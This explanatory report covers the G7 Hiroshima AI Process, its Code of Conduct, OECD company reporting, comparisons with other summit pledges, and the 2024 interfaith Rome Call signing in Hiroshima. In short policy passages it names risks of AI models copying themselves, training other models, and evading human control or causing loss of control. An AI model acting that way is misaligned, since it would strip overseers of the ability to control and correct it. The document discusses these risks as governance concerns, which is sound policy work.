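# Hiroshima and AI: the G7 process, the interfaith Rome Call and Micron's memory plant

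## The 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima and the AI rules it led to

Hiroshima is the capital of Hiroshima Prefecture in western Japan. Three largely separate developments have tied it to artificial intelligence since 2023. In May 2023 the G7 leaders met in the city and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's work on shared, voluntary rules for the most capable AI systems. In July 2024 religious leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics there, a statement of principles that the Vatican promotes. The American chipmaker Micron, which announced a large investment just before the summit, is expanding a plant in the prefecture that makes memory for AI chips.

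The G7, or Group of Seven, is a forum of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. It has no founding treaty and no power to make law. Each year one member holds the presidency and hosts a summit, as Japan did in 2023. The G7 often relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly rich democracies, for research and follow-up. The OECD published its AI Principles in 2019, and the G7 built its own AI texts on them.

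Kishida Fumio, Japan's prime minister at the time, held a parliamentary seat in Hiroshima and wanted a summit there to draw attention to nuclear disarmament. An American atomic bomb had destroyed the city in August 1945. AI played no part in the choice of city, which he announced in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By the time the leaders arrived, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) was hard to leave off the agenda. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. The Japanese legal scholar Hiroki Habuka wrote in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that such models had led people to expect AI to spread quickly, while even like-minded G7 countries governed it in different ways.

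### From a working lunch to a policy framework

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May, during a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). In the communiqué that followed, they told "relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group. The ministers had until the end of 2023 and were to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which brings governments and experts together on practical AI projects. Suggested topics included copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use.

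The leaders called for discussions, not for principles or a code of conduct, and in the same paragraph they accepted that members' approaches and policy instruments might vary.

The G7 ministers met online on 7 September 2023. In their statement, they endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities that members considered most pressing. The risks included disinformation and threats to intellectual property, privacy and security, and the opportunities included higher productivity and better healthcare. The ministers also promised the leaders guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and published ten draft principles.

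The G7 leaders welcomed two documents in a statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit. These were the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* (the Guiding Principles) and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (the Code of Conduct). The leaders called on developers to commit to the Code of Conduct, and told ministers to complete a wider framework and a work plan by the end of the year.

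Negotiators turned the September draft into the October text in under eight weeks. They extended the first principle, which had concerned safety measures before release, to cover the whole life of a system, and added an eleventh principle on training data, personal data and intellectual property. They also loosened the text by adding qualifications. Developers should now use watermarks and similar techniques "where technically feasible" and adopt international technical standards "where appropriate".

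On 1 December the ministers met online again and endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. The G7 ministers' statement of December 2023 lists its four parts: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and "project-based cooperation", which includes an international contest for ideas to counter disinformation. Under the accompanying work plan, ministers were to seek support from governments outside the G7, press developers to commit to the Code, and propose ways to monitor compliance. The monitoring work later produced the Reporting Framework, an OECD questionnaire for companies. Although the process was launched in Hiroshima, officials completed the rules through online meetings and written statements.

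### What the Guiding Principles and the Code contain

Both texts concern "advanced AI systems". The G7 defines these only as the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. Two legal scholars in Japan, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), suggest in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the G7 kept the definition loose so that it would still apply as the technology changed. The drawback is that, without a threshold for computing power or ability, each company has to decide for itself whether its systems count.

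The Guiding Principles and the Code have the same eleven headings and much of the same preamble. The Code is only for organisations that develop advanced AI, while the Principles also cover those that use it. The G7 added that the Principles should apply to everybody involved with such systems "when and as applicable".

Second, the Code is more detailed. For example, the Principles mention protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The Code also recommends limiting access to the weights, reviewing security regularly and running a programme to detect insider threats. There is at least one exception. The Principles say that developers should support appropriate transparency about training datasets, while the Code lists such transparency as one of several measures they "could" take.

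In December the ministers added a third text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It extends the eleven principles to everyone who designs, provides or uses advanced AI, but states that only developers can carry out some of them. It adds a twelfth principle on responsible use, under which people and organisations should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, and share information about new risks.

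The Code's eleven actions are easier to follow when grouped by function:

| Function | Actions | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release |
| Monitoring after release | 2 | Look out for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse; make it easy for outsiders to report them |
| Disclosure | 3, 4, 5 | Publish transparency reports on significant new releases; share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities; disclose risk management policies |
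| Security | 6 | Protect model weights, servers and datasets, including from insiders |
| Provenance | 7 | Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks |
| Research and standards | 8, 9, 10 | Prioritise safety research and work on problems such as climate change; contribute to technical standards |
| Data | 11 | Manage the quality of training data; protect personal data and intellectual property |

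The actions vary in how much they demand. Under Action 3, which is fairly concrete, a transparency report should include details of safety evaluations, the system's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Action 9, which encourages developers to work on climate, health and education, is closer to a statement of hope.

### Action 1 and its list of risks

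Action 1 is the longest of the eleven and shows most clearly how the Code works. Developers should combine several kinds of testing, done by both their own staff and independent outsiders. One kind is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. Developers should also document their datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can trace a problem to its origin.

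The G7 then names seven kinds of risk that deserve attention:

- **Weapons.** A system could make it easier, including for non-state groups, to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattack.** A system could help attackers to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The G7 notes that the same abilities can be useful for defence, and that a developer might have good reason to include them.
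- **Health and safety.** Systems that interact with one another or use tools could control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication.** Models could make copies of themselves or train other models.
- **Harm to individuals and society.** Examples include bias, discrimination and violations of privacy law.
- **Threats to democratic values and human rights.** Disinformation is the main example.
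- **Chain reactions.** A single event could set off others, with serious effects on as much as "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

This October 2023 list has aged well in some respects. It covers models that copy themselves and models that train other models, although much of the public debate at the time was about disinformation and copyright. But it has no separate entry for loss of human control, a gap that had become noticeable three years later. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that G7 digital ministers, meeting online in October 2026, discussed unintended AI behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

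The Code lists the risks more specifically than it describes what developers should do about them. Organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". A company that briefly considered self-replication and concluded that its model posed no such risk could fairly claim to have met that standard. The Code prescribes no test, sets no level of danger at which a developer should halt a release, and does not define an independent tester.

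Similar wording runs through the rest of the document. Most recommendations use "should", often softened by "as appropriate" or "where feasible". For others, such as safeguards for copyright-protected content, the G7 only "encourages" developers to act. The G7 is firmest with developers in the preamble, where it writes that they should not build or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, and calls such systems "not acceptable". But developers judge which risks are substantial. The word "must" appears once, in a sentence about states' existing obligations under human rights law.

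The Government of Japan has explained that the wording is somewhat abstract so that parties with different perspectives could accept it. Matsuo Yutaka, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, considered the amount of detail in the Code a great achievement and stressed that the G7 had needed only seven months.

### Can a voluntary text make a difference?

The Code is not legally binding, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy organisation, objected to this in June 2025. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that it told the G7 leaders voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked governments to turn the principles into enforceable law, prohibit AI uses that violate human rights, and require the termination of systems that evade human control. Even so,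 CAIDP called the launch of the process "critical progress" and later joined its community of partner organisations.

Defenders point out that G7 members were never going to adopt the same law. Habuka noted in his commentary for CSIS that in 2023 the EU and Canada were pursuing comprehensive, binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. All of them favoured "risk-based" regulation, but they meant different things by it. Under the EU's AI Act it meant sorting systems into four categories by purpose, while under the American government's risk management framework it meant assessing the likelihood and severity of harm for each system. Habuka concluded that the realistic aim was interoperability, meaning rules that differ between countries but can work together.

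On this view, the Code gives countries a common base. If each government draws on the same eleven actions when it writes its own rules, a company that follows the Code will already have done part of the work for every market, and will not have to pay for compliance several times over. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that the G7 is well placed to provide this base, because most companies that develop advanced AI have their headquarters in a member country. They admit that nobody can enforce the Code, but argue that such "soft law" can still influence behaviour. Companies may follow it as good practice or because they expect regulation. Business partners can refer to it in contracts, and courts can take it into account when deciding who is liable for harm.

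Habuka and Socol de la Osa were writing within a year of the Code's publication, so they were describing what soft law can do more than what the Code had done. They also found the Code highly compatible with G7 members' own rules, but some of that compatibility comes from the Code's general wording, since few national laws would conflict with a request to take "appropriate measures". Habuka wrote or co-wrote both pieces, so they are one line of argument developed over time rather than two independent assessments.

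Habuka and Socol de la Osa would also like governments to incorporate the Code into national regulation, and the G7 itself presented it as something for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The two sides still disagree about whether a voluntary stage brings binding rules closer or makes them easier to put off. The record so far gives CAIDP some reason for concern. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit. When G7 digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, they praised the Hiroshima AI Process and its revised system of company reports, but their declaration contains no plan to turn the Code into law.

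### The Friends Group and its Action Plan

The process has clearly gained supporters. On 2 May 2024, at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris, Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary framework for countries that support the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. According to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, Kishida said that members would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code. Gulf Today's *G7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour* (2024) reports that the G7 leaders welcomed this outside support at their June 2024 summit in southern Italy.

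The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, where Japan launched the Partners Community, through which companies and international organisations can support the group's work. Its 16 founding members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Countries that later joined the group included Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt, and new partners included Anthropic. This growth matched the Japanese government's aims, as its AI diplomacy prioritises countries of the Global South.

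By the second Tokyo meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, the Friends Group had 66 countries and regions, and the Partners Community had 38 organisations. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 34 Friends Group members that took part, about half the total, and nine countries that sent someone of ministerial rank.

The meeting produced an Action Plan for 2026, which lists projects under two headings, AI governance and the use of AI in society (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Most involve training or sharing information. Thailand's foreign ministry, for example, will host a workshop with the OECD on AI policy tools for Southeast Asia. The World Bank and Japan will run AI courses for member countries, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, will hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI.

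Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's technology regulator and a South Korean preparatory school are leading a study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other governance frameworks. Singapore and Japan also plan to map the Code against the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This work bears directly on the argument about a common base because it should show where, if anywhere, the Code connects different national systems and where it falls short.

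The plan formally commits members to very little, though. They will pursue it "on a voluntary basis", and no project requires a government to write the Code into law or to check whether companies follow it. The plan lists ministries or regulators from only four countries (Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore) as project leaders. Some company entries only describe existing work. Anthropic cites the safety documents it already publishes, and the software company Autodesk cites its AI "transparency cards".

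Membership has continued to grow since. 春夏冬 counted 70 countries and regions in the Friends Group in August 2026, including the EU as a member in its own right, and 52 organisations in the Partners Community in October. At their October meeting, the G7 digital ministers used the process as a starting point for discussing closer cooperation on the most advanced models. They also considered creating a dedicated high-level group to coordinate that work, but did not decide to do so.

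## How companies report under the Code, and how other summits' pledges compare

When the G7 leaders welcomed the Code in October 2023, there was no way to check whether companies followed it. Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and made putting the Code into practice a priority. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024 to monitoring the Code, and asked the OECD to work out how.

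The OECD drafted a questionnaire with the help of a task force of 17 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Several companies thus helped write questions they would later answer. Twenty organisations in ten countries, including developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems, tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, built an online form, and launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

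### What organisations submit and what the OECD checks

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its advanced AI systems
- who is responsible for AI risks internally, and how staff handle incidents
- how it helps people to recognise AI-generated content
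- its research on AI safety
- its efforts to spread the benefits of AI and help people understand it

The OECD built the questions around the Code's 11 actions. A few questions need only a yes or no, but most are open-ended, with no limit on length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours. (HAIP is the usual abbreviation for the Hiroshima AI Process.)

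To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot report. In January 2026 the rule also excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

An organisation answers every question, attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and submits the form. As the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions, and that any links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", which it describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. Organisations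 are supposed to report again at least every 12 months.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page for failing to renew its report, giving false information, or acting inconsistently with what it reported. Because the OECD does not examine the answers itself, it would probably depend on journalists, researchers or employees to point out false ones.

### What the first reports contained

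The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. The organizations that reported ranged from Microsoft and Google to a South Korean preparatory school and a German advisory firm with fewer than ten employees.

The most thorough outside study so far is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which the Brookings Institution published with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The study covers the 24 reports available by late November 2025, and also draws on a survey of people who work on AI and interviews with some of the framework's designers and users. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees.

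The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI, others as companies that use it. The reports ranged from nine pages to Microsoft's 60.

More seriously, Bogen and colleagues found little in the reports that an outsider could verify. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark results, that would show how well these worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining what X involves. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without describing how they removed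 personal details from training data.

The survey is weaker evidence. The researchers recruited its 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the AI field as a whole. About half knew of the framework but not in any detail. If anything, awareness elsewhere is likely to be lower, since people on such lists tend to follow AI policy. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports, and that one co-author has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. The study is nonetheless fairly critical of large companies' reports.

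The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, was published in September 2025, covers 20 reports and is more descriptive. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and similar tools were still mainly at the pilot stage. The OECD had not verified the companies' answers, so these findings show only what companies chose to report.

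### Two answers to the same question

The first item on the form is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks the most severe risks under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches "High" capability, the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it needs them before developing the model any further. OpenAI also rates risks by likelihood and impact, and sorts them into acceptable risks, risks that need reducing, and unacceptable ones. It does not explain in the answer what a model would have to be able to do to count as "High" or "Critical", so readers have to consult the Preparedness Framework for those definitions.

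The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that directs readers to the risk section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of Anthropic's other answers follow the same pattern, which helps explain why its report was ten pages long and OpenAI's was 30.

A company that gives a short answer may have disclosed more elsewhere. Many of these answers point to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, which describes the company's bug bounty programmes and how outsiders can report safety problems. But a company can rewrite a web page at any time without submitting a new report, which makes changes in its practices hard to trace. Bogen and colleagues noticed that, among developers in general, those under the closest public scrutiny could have answered in most detail but sometimes wrote the least and relied on documents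 they had published elsewhere. They recommend that companies copy the relevant text into the report, although under the OECD's rules one sentence with a working link is a complete answer.

### Should anyone score the reports?

One way to put pressure on companies would be to rank their reports. Three researchers in Japan, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, tested the idea in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). They had interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the people who had written the reports. On 3 June 2025 they invited interviewees, officials and academics to the University of Tokyo and showed them criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly.

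The interviews help explain why. Companies were writing for different readers, including international bodies, regulators, business customers, the general public and their own staff. A report that reassures a customer's engineers may be of little use to consumers, and a single score would hide this. Ema and colleagues also warn that companies would start writing reports to raise their scores, and that ranking could discourage them from reporting at all. They would rather give companies credit for the act of reporting and leave audits to separate schemes. They suggest an annual summit in Hiroshima where participants could share good practice.

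The objections came from a group that included many companies that a ranking could hurt. Seven of the 11 companies interviewed were Japanese and four were American. The eight other organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews. Still, the worry about participation is reasonable because the scheme is voluntary.

Bogen and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that a company with strong safety practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell it apart from a company with weak ones. They recommend more figures, tools for filtering reports by type and size of organisation, and a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, but they do not call for a league table. Their approach seems more promising than ranking, because most objections to ranking concern a single score and apply much less to asking a company to publish an error rate or name its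 auditor.

Companies told both the OECD and the Tokyo researchers that preparing a report had brought their technical, legal and management teams together and clarified who was responsible for what. This is plausible, but it rests on the companies' own accounts and does not show that their AI systems became safer.

### Version 2.0 and who uses it

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the reporting form in Paris, alongside the meeting of G7 digital ministers. The new form is simpler and more structured, and is meant particularly for small and medium-sized companies. It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications with them and those that only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The OECD also added material on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and links to its catalogue of tools for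 trustworthy AI.

The new structure addresses one of the main complaints about the first round, that organisations did not know which role they were supposed to write in. The OECD still does not verify the reports, and says on the page where it lists them that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication.

At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form, and the pledge list has about 55 names. By 30 November 2026, roughly 20 of those organisations had published a new report and 35 had not. Some organisations that were not on the list also reported, including Anthropic, Hitachi and the telecoms company NTT. In total, the OECD's page showed 35 reports from October and November 2026, 31 of which appeared on 2 October.

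Most leading Western developers are among the 35: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian company Cohere and apparently Google. Mistral AI and Amazon pledged to report but had not yet done so. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI appear on neither list, although Meta sat on the task force that helped design the questionnaire.

The growth was also uneven. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had produced none in the first round. Many of the new French participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelancing marketplace Malt, use AI in their services but do not build the most advanced models. 春夏冬 pointed out that Japan, which started the process, accounted for seven of the 31 October reports, the same number as in the first batch of 19.

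Only 16 of the 25 organisations in the first round had reported again by the end of November. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks, had gone more than a year without reporting, long enough for the OECD to remove them from the brand page under its rules. They can still submit at any time, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review. The OECD has also begun publishing shorter analyses of the new reports, including a December post on AI agents, *Governing agentic AI*.

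### How the Code compares with Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. In May 2024, around the Seoul summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments issued a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Like the Code, all three texts are legally non-binding.

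| Text | Who adopted it | China | United States | Must companies set risk thresholds? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct (2023) | G7 leaders, for companies to follow | No | Yes | No | The OECD, for completeness only |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, others later | Through companies | Through companies | Yes, their own | No designated body |
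| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries and international bodies | Yes | No | No | Nobody |

The Bletchley Declaration has the broadest political support of the four, because both China and the United States joined it, but it gives companies very little to do. Governments said that developers of the most advanced AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce risks. The Paris statement covers access, jobs and the environment more fully, but the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign it.

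The Seoul commitments are considerably stricter about risk than the Code. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The Code has no equivalent, since the G7 asks developers only to "devote attention" to a list of risks. The Seoul signatories also included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, which could not have submitted a report under the Hiroshima scheme.

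The weakness of the Seoul text is that companies choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They also publish their safety frameworks in whatever form they like. The Hiroshima scheme has a common questionnaire, a public archive and an annual deadline, so outsiders can at least see which companies have stopped reporting.

Hiroshima reporting and the Seoul commitments can work together. The "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's report are thresholds of the kind that the Seoul commitments require, and the company had a regular occasion to explain them in the Hiroshima questionnaire. But Meta, xAI and Mistral AI all signed in Seoul, and none had published a Hiroshima report by the end of November 2026.

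### The G7 and the Paris Call in autumn 2026

The G7 digital ministers returned to the subject of the most advanced AI models when they met online on 20 October 2026. France, as chair, then issued a statement on AI security, which 春夏冬 summarised from the Japanese government's translation. The statement distinguishes dangers that arise from a model's own unintended behaviour from deliberate misuse, such as mounting cyberattacks or developing chemical and biological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about both before and after release, and the statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

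For this, France proposed drawing on existing work, including the Reporting Framework, international standards bodies and a network of government-backed institutes that evaluate advanced AI. 春夏冬 saw this as good for Japan, which can contribute a scheme it already helps run instead of competing over the design of a new one. But the current reports would be of limited help with a fast-moving incident, because companies submit them about once a year and nobody verifies them.

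On 9 November France hosted another international meeting on AI security, which ended with a document known as the Paris Call. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, joined online and called for international cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press (2026) in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. But she did not sign the Paris Call, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Takaichi told the meeting that Japan wanted to host its own AI summit soon.

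## The July 2024 signing of the Rome Call by religious leaders

Religious leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima in July 2024, whereas G7 officials completed most of their AI rules online. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's think tank on bioethics, had launched the Call in Rome on 28 February 2020, and the text does not mention Hiroshima. The 2024 event added signatories and produced two further documents.

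### What the Rome Call contains

The first signatories were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. According to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024), the Academy and the Italian government had drafted the text with technology companies, including the signatories Microsoft and IBM.

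The Call has chapters on ethics, education and rights. It promotes "algor-ethics", the Academy's term for building ethical principles into an AI system from the start of its design. The copy of the Call in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) ends with a one-line explanation of each of its six principles:

- transparency: everyone must be able to understand AI systems
- inclusion: all people have equal dignity, so AI systems must treat nobody unfairly
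- responsibility: someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does
- impartiality: AI systems must not follow or create biases
- reliability: AI must be reliable
- security and privacy: AI systems must be secure and respect users' privacy

The principles are general, as the line on reliability shows, but other parts of the Call are more specific. The Call says that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and that governments should encourage new regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. The signatories commit only to considering a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn an algorithm's purpose and the logic behind its decisions.

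Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call at the Vatican in January 2023. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) lists Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum, among those present. The network equipment maker Cisco signed in April 2024, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*.

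### Two days in Hiroshima

The Hiroshima event, "AI Ethics for Peace", took place on 9 and 10 July 2024. Its organisers were Religions for Peace Japan, the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. By their count, more than 150 people from 13 nations took part, representing 11 religions, and the Call gained 16 new signatories.

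Scientists, UN officials and company executives spoke on the first day. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco sent senior people, but all three had already signed the Call, so the new signatories were religious leaders. According to the programme in the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the second day was to begin with testimony from an atomic bomb survivor. Participants would then walk to the Peace Memorial Park and lay wreaths at the cenotaph before the signing. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) describes a moment's silence in front of the ruined domed building that commemorates the 140,000 people killed.

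Most of the new signatories came from religions with roots in Asia. Religions for Peace Japan lists Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith among them, while the Vatican's press release leaves out Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism but includes Zoroastrianism. The president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists and leaders of Shinto sects signed. Bhai Sahib Bhai Mohinder Singh, who chairs a Sikh organisation, said at the ceremony that the Call "provides a much-needed global moral check", AFP reported.

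The organisers said the Call was now "representative of most people on the planet", citing a Pew Research Center figure that 85 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religion. That figure does not measure how many of those people agree with the Call or have heard of it. Many religions also have no single leader who could sign on behalf of all their followers.

Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped coordinate the gathering, told Religion News Service that bringing Muslim and Jewish representatives together had not been easy. The war in Gaza was then in its tenth month. In his view, religions make no progress by debating theology, but can work together on something that benefits humanity.

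### The Addendum, the Appeal and the Pope's message

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, presented the *Hiroshima Addendum* on the first day. It applies the Call's six principles to generative AI, and the Vatican announced that it would become an integral part of the Call. The addendum adds little on impartiality, reliability, or security and privacy, but substantially changes the other three.

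The 2020 Rome Call used "transparency" to mean that people could understand an AI system, while the Addendum uses it to mean that they can immediately recognise an image, video, sound or text as machine-made. The new meaning does not replace the old one, because a viewer could know that a video is artificial without knowing how the model produced it. The Addendum also extends inclusion to the world's languages, cultures and traditions.

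The Addendum calls responsibility "accountability" and turns it into a demand for standards to certify where digital content comes from and for a reliable way to trace its history. These measures could help expose a forged video, but they would not help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, because nobody doubts where that decision came from. The 2020 principle that someone must answer for what a machine does covers both cases.

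The requests on labelling and tracing resemble one of the actions in the G7's Code of Conduct, which came out nine months earlier. Unlike the Code, the Addendum does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that copy themselves. It also does not specify who should write the new standards.

The four organisers presented the *Hiroshima Appeal* on the second day. It is mostly about war. They express "grave concerns" about reports of attacks by autonomous drones, which can strike without human judgement, and about the danger that people will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. They ask governments and the United Nations to deal with these concerns as quickly as possible.

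The Appeal ends with a call for the world to settle its differences peacefully so that all armed conflicts stop immediately, to abolish nuclear weapons, and to use AI only for the good of humanity and never "to harm or destroy life". The organisers base their commitment on the Golden Rule, the teaching found in many religions that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves.

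Taken literally, the last request would rule out almost any use of AI in combat, including weapons under close human control. But the organisers propose no treaty and do not name any of the 56 conflicts they mention. These omissions probably made the text easier for all four organisers to accept.

In *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting*, Pope Francis (2024) called on the world to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He wrote that machines should never "choose to take the life of a human being". Both quotations came from his speech to the G7 leaders in Italy a month earlier.

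Francis based his argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose among options by applying set criteria or drawing statistical inferences, but a decision also requires practical wisdom, which he believed only people have. He therefore argued that people must keep control of the choices that AI programs make. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his successor, Leo XIV (2026), took the same position on weapons and encouraged states due to meet in Geneva that November to take concrete steps towards a ban.

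In practice, choosing and deciding are hard to keep separate. IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) reports that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, told a conference in Rome in July 2026 that growing dependence on automated systems changes military operations even when a human officially has the final word. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without time to check it meets the formal requirement for human control but has hardly made a decision in Francis's sense.

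### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

The organisers chose Hiroshima because, according to the Vatican release, "no other city like it bears witness to the consequences of destructive technology", though the same could be said of Nagasaki. The Appeal describes both the bomb and AI as a "leading-edge technology". The lesson is that people once used a powerful new technology in war before they had learned to control it, and should not do so again.

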